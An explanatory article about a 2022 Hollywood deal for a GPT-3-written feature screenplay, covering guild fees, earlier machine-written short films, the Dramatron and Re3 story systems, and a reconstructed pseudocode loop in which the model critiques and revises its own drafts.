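# The 2022 deal for a feature film screenplay written entirely by AI

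## What was announced in 2022, and how a script deal works

In late 2022 the film data analyst Stephen Follows announced that he and a physicist, Eliel Camargo-Molina, had a contract with a Hollywood producer for a feature film screenplay to be written entirely by artificial intelligence. The AI was GPT-3, a text-generating system that the company OpenAI had released in 2020. Film-makers had already shot a few short films from machine-written scripts, mostly as curiosities, but this producer was paying professional rates for a full-length script. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the two allied unions of US film and television writers, also learned of the project well before the guild's 2023 strike.

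### The announcement

In *How we got hired to create an AI-generated feature film screenplay*, Follows wrote that he had spent six months working in secret on "a real-world experiment". He and Camargo-Molina had a deal with "an established Hollywood film producer". Neither man belonged to the guild, but the contract followed its standard rates and terms. It barred them from naming the producer or revealing what was in the script. They could talk freely about the process, and planned to do so the following week at the Future of Film Summit, an industry conference, and a month later in a podcast.

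The post is undated, but the other evidence fits late 2022. The screenwriter John August writes in *My history with AI* (2023) that Follows first approached him in June 2022, and the promised podcast, Follows and Camargo-Molina's *Authored by AI* (2023), came out on 27 February 2023. Earlier summits were also scheduled for November. Bubble Agency's *Dynamic New Film Summit Launches in London* (2019) gives 26 November for that year's event, and befores & afters' *Event preview* (2020) gives 18 to 20 November for the next. If the announcement came around then, the podcast was some weeks late.

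Neither Follows nor Camargo-Molina came from screenwriting. In the first episode of the podcast *AI Writes Movies*, they introduced themselves as outsiders in their own fields. Follows had spent about a decade studying how the film industry works and sharing his findings with film-makers, and he also ran an agency that raises money for charities through storytelling. Camargo-Molina was a theoretical physicist at Uppsala University who studied the very early universe and liked collaborating with artists. They had met a couple of years earlier and were talking over Zoom during the pandemic when Camargo-Molina brought up GPT-3. OpenAI was then restricting access, so he applied, expecting to show that the model was a parlour trick. Once he had access, he sent Follows a series of alarmed messages instead. He also used GPT-3 to write two paragraphs of a successful grant application, linking his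 research to biology and chemistry, and checked them against the literature afterwards.

The secrecy was apparently only partial. By the time the pair recorded that first episode, they had talked to around 50 people and, by Camargo-Molina's account, told them about the Hollywood deal. They withheld the producer's identity and the story. Almost everything known about the contract's terms therefore comes from the two men who signed it. August adds, from his own conversation with them, that the producer was a guild signatory, meaning a company that has signed the guild's collective contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), and must follow it when hiring writers. That makes the claim about guild rates plausible. It also alarmed August enough that he called the guild.

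### How a development deal runs

One reader of the announcement asked Follows to just post the finished screenplay as a PDF. Follows explained that professional development means reworking the material with feedback, and that the first half of the time and money is spent on a ten-page treatment. The producer might not choose to "activate further parts of the deal" after that, so there might never be a finished screenplay.

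A script development deal is a contract under which a producer pays for a script in stages, called steps, and can stop after any of them. The first step is the treatment, a prose summary of the whole story. The producer gives notes, meaning criticism and requests for changes, and the writer acts on them. If the producer still wants the film, the writer turns the treatment into a first draft of the screenplay, with scenes and dialogue in the industry's format. After more notes, the writer revises the draft and delivers a final one. The producer may then order a rewrite, or a lighter pass called a polish, and can hire a different writer for either.

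The arrangement lets a producer find out whether the story works before paying for a script of about a hundred pages. Follows had announced a feature screenplay by an AI, but the contract could run as designed and still end with ten pages of prose and no dialogue.

A producer who stops a script deal partway must still pay for what the writer has delivered, but the writer risks losing the fees for steps the producer never orders. The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) requires the company to pay for each delivery within seven days, whether or not it likes the result or finds financing for the film. The company must also pay something when work begins, which in 2022 was at least $6,135 or a tenth of the fee for the first delivery, whichever was more. A producer who hated GPT-3's treatment would have had to pay for it anyway.

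The Writers Guild of America's 2023 settlement limited a producer's freedom to stop after the first step. According to the guild's summary, a company that hires a writer for a screenplay at up to twice the guild minimum must now commission a second step. The studios had first rejected the idea and offered instead to hold meetings to educate executives about screenwriters' unpaid work. Follows and Camargo-Molina signed before this rule took effect.

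Writers without a deal normally do that work unpaid, which helps explain why having one meant something. Dave Reynolds, a co-writer of *Finding Nemo*, described the process to Follows and Camargo-Molina on the podcast, in *We Show It to a Pro*. A big producer's staff once approached him about a film on the turtles of the Galápagos, but could not tell him whether it was animated or whether the turtles talked. He said writers in that position go home, invent a story, pitch it, hear what is wrong with it and go home to try again, all unpaid, because they want the job. The two newcomers with a text generator had got past that stage and were being paid for the treatment.

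In return, they assigned the rights to the script to the producer. Follows told a reader who wanted a PDF that he and Camargo-Molina therefore could not publish it. Assigning the rights is ordinary for a commissioned screenplay, but this deal raised the question of what two people can sign away if a machine did the writing. The lawyers answered it by treating the two men as the writers.

### What the fees came to

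Follows told Reynolds that the deal was "at WGA minimums". He named no sum, but the guild publishes its minimums, and those below applied from 2 May 2022 to 1 May 2023. They depend on whether the film's budget is above or below $5 million, and on whether the writer invents the story or adapts an existing work. GPT-3 was to generate a new story, so the relevant rates are those for an original screenplay.

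| Step | Film costing under $5 million | Film costing $5 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original treatment | $36,796 | $60,932 |
| First draft of the screenplay | $31,979 | $60,932 |
| Final draft | $12,445 | $30,597 |
| All three | $81,220 | $152,461 |
| Separate rewrite, if ordered | $26,646 | $40,622 |
| Separate polish, if ordered | $13,332 | $20,312 |

By these figures, the treatment accounts for 45% of the money for a cheap film and 40% for a more expensive one, so Follows's "half" was roughly right. At the lower fee, a ten-page treatment works out to about $3,700 a page.

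Under the scale, a writer who adapts someone else's story gets $71,061 for the same three steps at the lower rate, about $10,000 less than one who invents the story. In this project, the two men proposed to have software invent the story.

Guild terms are worth more than the fee. In 2022 an employer under the MBA also paid a little over 23% on top of the fee for pension, health insurance and parental benefits. If the producer makes the film, its credited writers also receive residuals, which are payments for reuse. They get 1.2% of what the distributor takes in from television and streaming, but nothing from cinemas. If the distributor took in $10 million from television and streaming, the writers would receive $120,000. Follows expected the usual terms, and told Reynolds that he and Camargo-Molina would get the guild's benefits as well as its minimums.

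These sums are small for a Hollywood producer but not for most writers, and many unproduced screenwriters are working towards a first sale at this level.

### Language models, prompts and context windows

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. In *AI That Writes 101*, the podcast's third episode, Follows and Camargo-Molina edited interviews with nine AI researchers and authors into a single lecture on what that involves. Amandalynne Paullada, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared the training to a card game in which the player sees five words in a row, guesses the sixth, and is rewarded for a correct guess. Repeating this for a vast number of word sequences produces a set of probabilities for which words tend to follow others.

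In GPT-3 those probabilities come from 175 billion numbers called weights. After each wrong guess during training, some weights are raised slightly and others lowered. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that guessing well takes more than counting which words appear next to each other. To choose between "he" and "she", a model has to track which character the sentence is about. To choose a verb for a table, it needs something like a grasp of what tables do. Singh said researchers understood only at a very low level how billions of small adjustments produce that ability.

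The model writes new text by the same kind of guessing. It takes the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, a research centre, explained that users can adjust settings so that the model picks less obvious words. This is one reason the same request can produce a different story each time.

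The text a user supplies to start this process is called the prompt. With Reynolds on the call, the pair asked GPT-3 for five pitches for a romantic comedy about a dyslexic baker who falls in love with a woman he is allergic to. Reynolds liked the fourth, which the model had titled "Flour Power", so Camargo-Molina typed an instruction to develop it. The model expanded the pitch into a short synopsis and added that the baker was allergic to flour. When asked how he could bake, the model generated the explanation that he used alternative ingredients.

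GPT-3 could follow the instruction "Develop the fourth one" because the five pitches were still part of the text it was continuing. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Camargo-Molina put GPT-3's at about 3,000 words, compared with perhaps 50 for the models that film-makers had used some years earlier. He thought this was the key to the whole project, because a writer who cannot look back at a draft cannot revise it. Nothing the two men typed changed the model's weights, so once a passage fell outside the window, it had no influence on what came next unless someone put it back in.

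The ten-page treatment in the contract is about as long as GPT-3's entire window, which also had to hold the instructions and the reply. A feature screenplay is several times longer, so the opening scene could not have been in the window when the model wrote the last one. A commenter on the announcement who had worked on AI-written mini-episodes of the television series *Stargate* reported that keeping a script coherent beyond two or three pages had been really difficult. The pair's approach was to write code that split the work into many small requests. When Follows made the announcement, it was still unclear whether this could keep a story coherent for a whole film, and he had warned Reynolds that they might do "a terrible job".

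### Why they did it, and why they made a podcast

Follows drew his reasons from the history of technology. Industrial machines took over work that needed strength and repetition, then computers took over calculation, and satellite navigation meant people no longer had to know the way. He expected AI to soon do the same for some creative work, with models acting as "co-writers, collaborators and creative partners" and not merely as tools. He did not predict that artists would disappear, but he thought that ideas of authorship and intellectual property would need rethinking and that many people in creative jobs would have to learn new skills.

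That argument can be made without selling a screenplay, but the deal turned a general prediction into specific problems that a real producer and real lawyers had to settle, such as who signs the contract and who gets the credit. Insisting that the model do all the creative work served the same purpose. Follows called the project a science experiment when Reynolds asked whether every word would be the AI's, and said that the two of them did not intend to keep using the method.

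He also told his readers that the point was the journey, not the output. That is a fair description of an experiment, but it means the experiment can hardly fail in public. Because the script was kept private, people outside the deal had only the pair's own account of the process and could not judge whether GPT-3 had written anything worth filming.

They gave most of that account on the podcast, and Follows told Reynolds that they were spending the fee from the producer on making the series. They recorded a couple of interviews a week for months, with film-makers, comedians, computer scientists and others. Follows admitted that the interviews also gave him and Camargo-Molina free advice, because they could ask the experts about that week's problems with the script.

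Camargo-Molina mostly wanted artists, and others thinking about what AI would do to their work, to help shape how it develops. He compared AI to a train whose track people are laying as it moves, and complained that large corporations were laying most of it. Follows thought unions tended to let studios work out a new technology first and then strike over it several years later. He hoped that talking openly about the deal would get writers to act sooner, though he had no rule of his own to propose.

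*Authored by AI* had five episodes, which Follows credits to himself, Camargo-Molina, Isadora Campregher Paiva, Bob Schultz and Jessica Yung. The first four came out on the same day in February 2023 and the fifth on 16 May. By then Follows and Camargo-Molina no longer had to persuade people that the subject was urgent, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people who had never heard of GPT-3 were asking it to write scenes.

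## Scripts written by machines before the deal, 2016 to 2021

Until Camargo-Molina got access to GPT-3, Follows's idea of an AI-written film was *Sunspring*, a 2016 short by the British director Oscar Sharp, whom he had worked with before. Its sentences are mostly grammatical, but few relate to the one before. In 2020, two film students used GPT-3 to produce a scene that followed one line of events for several minutes. This was a big advance, but a feature usually runs at least an hour and a half, and none of these early projects produced a story even a quarter that long.

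### Sunspring

Sharp met Ross Goodwin at New York University, where Sharp was studying film and Goodwin technology and the arts. Goodwin had written proclamations for President Obama and then business letters for hire, until he worked out how to automate the letters, according to *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms*, a *Nautilus* extract from a 2019 book by the historian of science Arthur I. Miller. Sharp told Follows and Camargo-Molina that the two students first tried to build a screenplay generator by hand, using the story theories of the folklorist Vladimir Propp, the mythologist Joseph Campbell and the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, but none of these helped.

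Goodwin (2016) recalled that the university gave him access to its high-performance computers in December, and that he began training recurrent neural networks on them. A recurrent network processes text in order, here one letter at a time. After each letter, it updates a fixed-size set of numbers, which is its only record of the text so far, and uses them to estimate the next letter. Goodwin chose a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which retains earlier text better than simpler recurrent networks do, though still not for long.

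The two men trained the network on science fiction scripts, including every episode of *The X-Files*. It handled names poorly because they are less predictable than ordinary words, so Goodwin replaced every character's name with a single letter, as the screenwriting company ScreenCraft explained in a sceptical HuffPost post. The network then produced a script with two characters called H, and the film-makers had to rename one of them H2.

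They made the film for the Sci-Fi London 48-Hour Film Challenge, a contest that gives each team props and lines of dialogue to include and two days to deliver up to five minutes of film. These requirements became the seed text, the opening that the network had to continue. CBS News' *Movie written by artificial intelligence is strange and hilarious* lists the title, a future in which unemployed young people have to sell their blood, and a man taking a book from a shelf. The network then added one letter at a time until it had a whole screenplay.

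H speaks the line about selling blood, and H2 replies, "I was the one who was going to be a hundred years old." Later H tells her, "That was a big honest idea. I am not a bright light." One stage direction reads, "He is standing in the stars and sitting on the floor."

These sentences hold together because spelling, word order and script layout repeat many thousands of times in the training scripts, and a network can usually get them right from the last line or two. Plots connect events that are many pages apart. A gun on page 10 may matter on page 80, but a network like Goodwin's had lost all trace of it long before then. It also had few plots to learn from, since a collection of scripts with many millions of letters may contain only a few hundred stories.

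The media scholar Jonathan Cohn (2021), in *The Scientist of the Holy Ghost*, expected such a program to produce a perfectly average science fiction film and was surprised to find the script almost free of clichés. The program could avoid them because it made each letter likely given the letters just before it, but did not make the scene as a whole likely. A long run of small plausible steps can lead to a scene no writer would produce. The characters also keep saying that they don't know what is going on. Goodwin attributed this to the genre, whose heroes are always trying to understand their surroundings. Cohn doubts it, because nobody in *Sunspring* seems to want to find out. Another possible explanation is that "I don't know" is a passable reply to almost anything, so a system that retains almost nothing of the question is likely to produce it.

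### What the director and actors added

Sharp changed little of the text. He assigned the three roles at random, cut some lines to get under five minutes and dropped a scene that called for a truck they didn't have. Goodwin told Miller that Sharp did not edit for consistency, and that the actors spoke exactly the lines the machine generated.

The filmmakers made sense of the script through acting and staging. Cohn compared the script with the finished film and found that the actors play a love triangle for which the script has no basis. Near the end, H stands over the body of C, the third character, as though he has killed him, but in the script he comes up behind a man "to protect him". For the direction that C "fights the security force of the particles of a transmission on his face", the film shows a tablet computer scanning C's face while he laughs. Another direction has H speak "to Hauk,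 taking his eyes from his mouth", so the actor, Thomas Middleditch, coughs up a plastic eyeball. Cohn points out that he could just as well have looked away from the other man's mouth. The script has no character called Hauk. The name probably comes from *Escape from New York*, one of the training scripts, which has a police commissioner by that name.

The network also generated an instruction for H to pull the camera. The film-makers revealed that he is holding nothing, a choice that FlowingData's *Sci-fi short film scripted by machine learning algorithm* (2016) singles out as brilliant human interpretation. Although the network wrote every word, viewers can follow the film mostly because of what people added.

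Audiences also supply some of the meaning themselves. The comedian Alice Fraser told Follows that people are very good at filling gaps with their own ideas, as they do when they see a rabbit in a cloud or a poem in fridge magnets. That is probably enough for a five-minute film, but it is hard to imagine an audience doing it for ninety minutes.

### The sequels

*Sunspring* reached the contest's top ten. At the award ceremony, an interviewer questioned the network, and one of its answers ended "My name is Benjamin", so Sharp and Goodwin gave it that name. In 2017 they made *It's No Game* for the same contest. The film features David Hasselhoff and is about writers striking over artificial intelligence.

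*Zone Out* (2018) was an attempt to automate the production as well as the script. According to McKernan's *Zone Out (via The Brain That Wouldn't Die)* (2018), the system had two days to assemble a film from old public-domain footage, with the faces of the *Sunspring* actors pasted over the original ones. In the new dialogue, one character asks, "Are you sure you need a problem?" People still had to supply the plot set-up and help match the footage to the dialogue.

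The fourth film used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Sharp and Goodwin trained the model on action films for a documentary series that Robert Downey Jr. was making. The film was still unreleased when Penny and Sharp screened it at a technology camp (*Storytelling in the Age of AI*, 2023). Sharp told the audience they had let the model run for 400 pages, enough for three or four features, and that page after page was misogynistic. He wanted to film, as satire, a scene in which Superman beats up Lois Lane, but a friend warned him that Warner Bros. would spend a decade suing him. He chose a couple of other pages instead, which as written plainly describe a sexual assault, and had the two actors play them as if the man were in an action movie and the woman in a horror film.

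By then a machine could easily produce feature-length text. Two of the 400 pages made it to the screen, and Sharp says he picked them mainly for the heroine's name.

### GPT-3 and Calamity AI

Jacob Vaus and Eli Weiss were film students at Chapman University in California when they started Calamity AI, a series of shorts made with GPT-3. Vaus had come across Shortly Read, a website for people with writer's block that used GPT-3 to continue whatever text the user typed. He entered a screenplay scene heading, and GPT-3 continued in the same format. Unlike Goodwin, he did not have to train a model, because GPT-3 had already learned what scripts look like from its general training data.

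Their best-known early film, *Solicitors* (2020), lasts under four minutes. A young man knocks at a woman's door and says he is a Jehovah's Witness, and she tells him she doesn't talk to solicitors. A human wrote the first 20 seconds and GPT-3 wrote the rest, according to Digital Trends' *A.I. creativity is improving fast. This hilarious GPT3-generated film is proof*. In GPT-3's part, the visitor, Rudy, tells her he was a drug dealer who ran down two women while fleeing the police. "But they lived. I didn't," he says. He tells her God then promised to bring him back to life if he came to this house and told her the whole story. She invites him in for dinner, and at the end of the film she shoots him.

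Rudy's speech is ridiculous, but unlike anything in *Sunspring*, it tells a story in which each event leads to the next and the last one explains why he is at the door. Weiss thought the script hit all the beats a story needs, "even if in an odd way", and Vaus was struck by how it returned to details from the opening.

Vaus told Follows that GPT-3 was good at beginnings. It could set a scene and find an event to start a plot, such as a family leaving on a vacation. It was worse at following through, and would lose track of where a scene was taking place or which character was speaking. Vaus compared its scripts to a dream in which you are talking to your mother, look away, and turn back to find your brother. Asked whether it was more like a word processor on steroids or a writing partner, he chose the word processor, but added that it had felt like working with a "strange monkey" that went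 wherever it liked.

His results make sense given how the model works. GPT-3 was trained on many openings, and an opening has nothing before it to contradict. Each later line has to agree with more of what the script has already established.

*AI Generated Script* (Vaus and Weiss, 2022), the pair's next account of their method, describes how they chose the script for *Date Night* from three GPT-3 continuations. They gave the model one line of action and one speech, in which a couple sit at a long table drinking wine and the man, Benny, proposes a game. In one continuation Benny stabs his girlfriend Julia, and in another he disappears and she goes looking for him. They filmed the third, in which he hypnotises her and dances on the table. By their account, the model was struggling to stay on track by this point, with moods swinging from line to line, and near the end Julia says, "I think we're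 in a movie."

They held the actors to the exact words, typing error included, but asked them to imagine that a real person had written the script. They shot it like a naturalistic drama. As with *Sunspring*, the actors had to supply the characters' motives. Ashton Herrild, who played Rudy in *Solicitors*, said there was no underlying meaning in the script to find, "only to bestow".

### Liked for being odd

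People liked these films largely for their mistakes, so it is fair to question how much any of them proved. Sharp told Follows and Camargo-Molina that *Sunspring* got attention for the same reason as videos of robots falling over. ScreenCraft's post had compared the film to Mad Libs, the children's game of filling blanks in a story with random words. Cohn likes the film much more, but he too argues that its incoherence makes it fascinating.

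Vaus agreed that in the film industry part of the appeal was "look at how wacky this script is!" He expected people to be less friendly once the shorts became really compelling. He also thought viewers who knew nothing about the AI would take his films for absurd dark comedies by a director with strange tastes. That is a respectable result for a four-minute YouTube short, which can make no sense as long as it is funny, but a producer paying guild rates for a feature would want a different kind of script.

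According to As Follows, Hollywood producers who heard that an AI could write a film would ask Sharp for a script. He would generate one, and they would ask if he could make it good. "Well, no, this isn't a coherence machine," he told them. His system could arrange text in the shape of a screenplay, but he and his cast had to supply any sense in the finished film.

### Coherence over length

Camargo-Molina thought GPT-3 had changed this, mainly because it could take in about 3,000 words, while a model like the one behind *Sunspring* could take in around 50. At around 200 words per screenplay page, that is 15 pages compared with a quarter of a page. The comparison is rough because an LSTM has no fixed window, and earlier text gradually loses influence.

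His second reason was that GPT-3 could write working computer code, which fails if a later line contradicts what an earlier line has defined. A model that could avoid such contradictions might also write a script that stayed consistent about details such as a character's allergy to flour.

Fifteen pages is still well short of a feature, and scripts went wrong long before that limit. All of *Solicitors* would have fitted easily in the context window, yet at about that length Vaus was already seeing characters and places become inconsistent. A longer window lets a model draw on more of the story so far, but does not give it a plan for what should happen next. If the model writes an odd plot turn, it continues from it as if a writer had intended it.

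Professionals with better resources had the same problem. In November 2021, actors from the *Stargate* television series gave an online reading of a script in which AI had written every line and stage direction, according to Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Join the World Premiere of Stargate AI* (2021). Laurence Moroney, who led Google's work promoting AI to developers, built the system. Brad Wright, who co-created the series, found the script interesting but said it contained a lot of gibberish. In VentureBeat's *Can AI write an episode of Stargate*, he called the project fantastic in some ways and "very unthreatening" in others.

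The *Stargate* commenter on Follows's announcement had struggled to get past two or three coherent pages. The commenter had since co-created another series, in which an AI told "a reasonably coherent story" over 10 to 15 pages, and had thought no one had got further. Follows was now promising a feature, and the commenter wanted to know whether he had solved the problem, and how.

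## 2022: how the system wrote

Follows's post outlines the method. He and Camargo-Molina had written a Python program that sent GPT-3 one small task after another. The program told GPT-3 to invent an idea for a film, develop it, give notes on the result and then act on the notes, and it repeated these steps many times. According to Follows, the two men supplied no genre, audience or budget, and GPT-3 wrote everything down to the dialogue. He left open whether designing such a system was itself a creative act.

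### The notes loop

Screenwriters spend much of their time rewriting, but Follows had not heard of anyone getting a machine to do it. In the first episode of his podcast with Camargo-Molina, he said GPT-3 turned out to be "pretty good at knowing what was wrong with something". The pair could ask it for a note, tell it to carry out the note, and then ask for another. After several rounds, he said, the writing was far better than the first attempt.

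GPT-3 could revise a story it had already generated, whereas the network behind *Sunspring* could only add text to the end. In Camargo-Molina's example, a user could tell GPT-3 to make a character called Jane angrier, and it would produce the same story with an angrier Jane. After seeing this ability, Camargo-Molina told Follows that GPT-3 could write a film. The program then automated the user's part as well, by prompting GPT-3 to identify what needed changing.

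GPT-3 was built to predict the next word, but it could also criticise a story, because its training text probably included many reviews and writing manuals. If a prompt contains a story followed by a request for its biggest weakness, criticism is the most likely continuation, though good criticism is harder to produce. Singh, one of the researchers on the podcast, told Follows and Camargo-Molina about testing GPT-3 on arithmetic. It got 80 or 90% of the answers right, and did much better with numbers that appear often in the training data. If story notes work the same way, GPT-3 would have been best at advice that fits thousands of scripts, such as raising the stakes, and worst at spotting a fault found in only one.

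Three or four weeks into the treatment, the pair still had nothing finished. Follows told Reynolds that engineering does not progress steadily like gardening. He compared it to constructing a building, which nobody moves into when the first floor is done. He said they had worked out how to get GPT-3 to do what they wanted, and that in three or four years the same techniques would be "taught on the back of soap cartons to five-year-olds".

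### What the pair did not publish

Although the contract let them discuss their method, the two men explained it only in general terms. Neither the announcement nor the podcast transcripts include the program or its prompts. They also did not say which version of GPT-3 they used, how many rounds of notes a piece of writing went through, or how the program decided that a draft was good enough. By their account no human selected anything, so if GPT-3 came up with several ideas for the film, the program needed some way to choose one, which they did not describe. Their talk at the Future of Film Summit, which Follows later added to the post as a video, may give more detail.

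Two of these gaps matter most. The pair did not release any passage as it read before and after a round of notes, so nobody else can check how much the notes improved it. They also did not explain how the program carried the story from one request to the next, which is roughly what the *Stargate* commenter wanted to know.

### A 20,000-word script and a 3,000-word window

A 100-page feature screenplay has about 20,000 words, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3's context window could hold. A program using GPT-3 therefore had to work on a few pages at a time and include enough background in each request to keep those pages consistent with the rest of the script.

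Rewriting takes the most room, since the old version and the new one must both fit. Suppose the program works on four pages at a time. The space might then divide up like this:

| What has to fit in the window | Words |
|---|---|
| Instructions and the note to act on | 100 |
| List of characters | 250 |
| Outline of the whole film | 500 |
| Summary of the script so far | 300 |
| Last page of the previous passage, word for word | 200 |
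| Old version of the four pages | 800 |
| New version of the four pages | 800 |
| Total | 2,950 |

These figures are only an illustration, but any real division has to add up to the same total. At four pages each, the script needs 25 passages. Each passage takes one request for a first draft and six more for three rounds of notes, because GPT-3 has to give each note and then act on it. Another request per passage updates the summary. That makes 200 requests for one draft of the film, which would take a person a lot of copying and pasting without a program.

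The summary is the weak point. By page 80 the script has about 16,000 words, so each word of the summary stands for more than 50 words of script. GPT-3 also has to choose what goes in the summary before it has written the scenes that will depend on it. Unlike a human writer, it cannot turn back to an earlier page. If someone hides a gun on page 10, the gun has to stay in the summary through 17 updates to be of any use on page 80.

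The other way to keep the gun is to put it in the outline from the start. Every request includes the outline, so its contents are always available. A system like this therefore has to settle the long-range parts of the plot early, in a few hundred words, and the film's quality depends mostly on those words.

GPT-3 would also have had to revise the ten-page treatment in parts, and the full treatment could not have fit in its context window while it wrote the screenplay. The program would have had to shorten the treatment to an outline, or send GPT-3 only the part covering the current scene with a line or two about the rest.

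### A reconstruction of the loop

The pseudocode below is a reconstruction, not the pair's program. The instructions to create, develop, give notes and act on those notes come from Follows's announcement. The summaries are one simple way to deal with the length limit, and the numbers come from the example above. Each "ask" is a separate request to GPT-3, which receives only the text in brackets.

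```
function improve(text, background, rounds):
    repeat rounds times:
        note = ask("What is the biggest problem here?", background, text)
        text = ask("Rewrite this to fix the problem.", background, text, note)
    return text

idea       = ask("Invent an idea for a feature film.")
idea       = improve(idea, nothing, 3)
characters = ask("Describe the main characters.", idea)
outline    = ask("Outline the film in 25 parts.", idea, characters)
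outline    = improve(outline, idea + characters, 3)

script, summary, last_page = nothing

for each part of the outline:
    background = characters + outline + summary + last_page
    passage    = ask("Write this part as a screenplay.", background, part)
    passage    = improve(passage, background, 3)
    script     = script + passage
    summary    = ask("Update this summary.", summary, passage)
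    last_page  = the final page of passage
```

With a different instruction and fewer parts, the same loop could write the treatment.

The program prompts GPT-3 to name the biggest problem in a passage, and GPT-3 will name one whether or not the passage needs work, so later rounds may change the writing without improving it. The code above stops after three rounds. A system with no human in it needs a better stopping rule, but that requires a reliable way to evaluate writing, and the only evaluator available here is the model that wrote the draft.

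Notes that concern more than one passage are even harder to address. Suppose GPT-3 generates a correct note on page 80 that a gun appears without any setup. The obvious fix is to mention the gun on page 10, but the program can only rewrite the four pages it is working on. It might have a character explain that the gun has been in the drawer for years, which would address the note but make the scene worse. A better fix would require the program to find the right earlier passage, change it, and check every passage in between. Producers often give notes like this. The pair may have solved the problem, but they did not say how.

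### Dramatron

That autumn, two groups of researchers published detailed explanations of their own systems for the same problem. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski et al., 2022) describes the first, Dramatron, which had an even smaller context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

The user gives Dramatron a logline, a summary of a story in a sentence or two. The system uses it to generate a title and a list of characters, then a plot as a series of scenes, descriptions of the places where they happen, and finally the dialogue for each scene. The results of one step go into the prompt for the next, a technique called prompt chaining. If the logline were about a baker who is allergic to the woman he loves, and the character list correctly described the allergy, the prompt for each of his scenes could include that description.

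The number of scenes makes little difference in a system like this, because the prompt for each scene contains the relevant parts of the plan but not the script so far. GPT-3's window would have had room for some of the earlier dialogue, but Dramatron wrote each scene without access to anything the characters had already said. Two people could have a terrible row in one scene and show no sign of it in the next, unless the plan mentioned the row.

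Mirowski and colleagues tested the system with 15 theatre and film professionals, who each wrote with it for two hours. The participants noticed that the system wrote scenes without taking earlier dialogue into account, and that the dialogue sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated itself. Repetition is an old problem with language models that can ruin even a single page, and the system's long-range planning had not fixed it.

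One of the professionals taking part asked about giving notes to the system, a step it didn't include. Follows and Camargo-Molina had based their whole program on that step.

Dramatron was meant for writing with a person, so the sessions show little about what it could have done alone. They still give outsiders something to judge, which the secret screenplay did not. Performers also staged scripts written with Dramatron at the Edmonton Fringe, a Canadian theatre festival, where people could buy tickets to see them.

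### Re3

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, October 2022) described a system closer to the pair's. The system, whose name stands for "recursive reprompting and revision", used GPT-3 and ran from start to finish without human help. It worked in four stages and wrote short stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, about ten times as long as earlier automatic systems had produced.

The first stage is planning. Given a premise of a few sentences, the program sends GPT-3 the unfinished sentence "The story is set in", which GPT-3 completes. The program then uses GPT-3 to generate up to three characters and an outline with three numbered points. Simple rules filter out the worst mistakes, such as a character named "protagonist".

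GPT-3 then drafts the story, writing four passages of about 200 words for each point in the outline. Before each passage, the program builds a new prompt from the most relevant facts about the characters and setting, the outline points already covered, a summary of the last few passages, the current outline point, and the exact text of the previous passage. The prompt includes less detail about earlier events because Yang and colleagues reasoned that a writer needs to know exactly what just happened but only roughly what happened many pages back.

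The third stage is called rewriting, but it actually selects from several versions of a passage. GPT-3 typically produces ten. One small model, trained on human-written stories, scores how well each version follows from the text before it, and another scores how well it fits the outline. The program discards versions that repeat themselves or switch to the first person, then keeps the best remaining version.

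The last step is editing. The program keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age, job and relatives, and compares every new passage with it. If it finds a contradiction, it prompts GPT-3 to correct the detail. Editing was the part that worked worst. The list allows only one value for each fact, so if a character named Lucy already has one friend and the story gives her a second, the program reports a contradiction.

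Yang and colleagues tested the whole system by generating stories from 100 premises and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to compare them with stories that GPT-3 had written without a plan. The workers judged that 60% of the Re3 stories had a coherent plot, against 46% of the others, and that 64% stuck to the premise, against 44%. These are solid gains, but about four in ten Re3 stories still failed on coherence at a length of about ten screenplay pages.

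The workers also thought that humans had written 83% of the Re3 stories, compared with 74% of the unplanned stories. This was an easy test to pass, since the workers took most of the unplanned stories for human work even though fewer than half had a coherent plot.

The researchers then removed one stage at a time. Without the plan, 47% of stories were coherent, against 63% for the full system in the same comparison. Without the selection stage, 42% were coherent, against 56% for the full system. Removing the editing stage made no clear difference. In a separate test of how well the program distinguished contradictory stories from consistent ones, it scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

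The pair's loop was more like Re3's editing stage than its selection stage, because it found a fault and told GPT-3 to fix it. In Re3, writing ten versions and keeping the best helped a lot, while finding and fixing faults did not. The comparison isn't exact, since Re3 checked only for contradictions about characters, and a note that a scene is dull might be easier for GPT-3 to act on. But the pair published no test of their own, so Re3's result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that repeated notes made the writing far better.

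One Re3 story shows that a plan can bring a story back to its plot without fixing earlier mistakes. The premise is that a student called Shannon falls through a time portal into the 19th century, where the outline has her meet and fall in love with a man called Jaxon. GPT-3 began with Shannon hurrying to meet her best friend Hannah, and then had Jaxon propose to Hannah. Because every prompt repeated the outline, later passages drifted back to the intended plot, and soon Jaxon was asking Shannon what she meant by being from the future. The proposal to Hannah stayed in the text, though an attentive human editor would have cut it.

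The usage figures that Yang and colleagues report add up to about 450 requests per short story, with more than 40 tokens processed for every token in the finished text. Each story cost a few dollars. A 20,000-word screenplay is about nine times as long, which suggests roughly 4,000 requests and a cost of tens of dollars if the method scaled evenly. The guild minimum for the treatment alone was hundreds of times that amount.

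It is unclear how well the method would have worked for longer stories. Yang and colleagues generated one story of 7,500 words, well under half the length of a feature script, by making outlines of outlines, but did not formally evaluate it. They thought the greatest obstacle to longer stories was the cost and difficulty of getting people to read and judge them.

### The session with Dave Reynolds

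The longest public sample of the writing Follows and Camargo-Molina got from GPT-3 is the romantic comedy about the dyslexic baker, which they developed on the podcast with Dave Reynolds. This was a demonstration, not a run of their program. Camargo-Molina typed the instructions, Follows read out the replies, and Reynolds made suggestions. Reynolds had agreed to come on without knowing what they would show him.

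The baker was supposed to be allergic to the woman he loves but, as Follows and Camargo-Molina's transcript of the call shows, GPT-3 had trouble with this from the beginning:

| GPT-3's pitch | Who is allergic to what |
|---|---|
| "The Dyslexic Baker and the Allergic Woman" | The baker, to the woman |
| "The Allergic to Love" | The woman, to love |
| "A Case of the Butterflies" | Nobody, though the woman has "a severe case of butterflies" |
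| "Flour Power" | The baker, to the woman |
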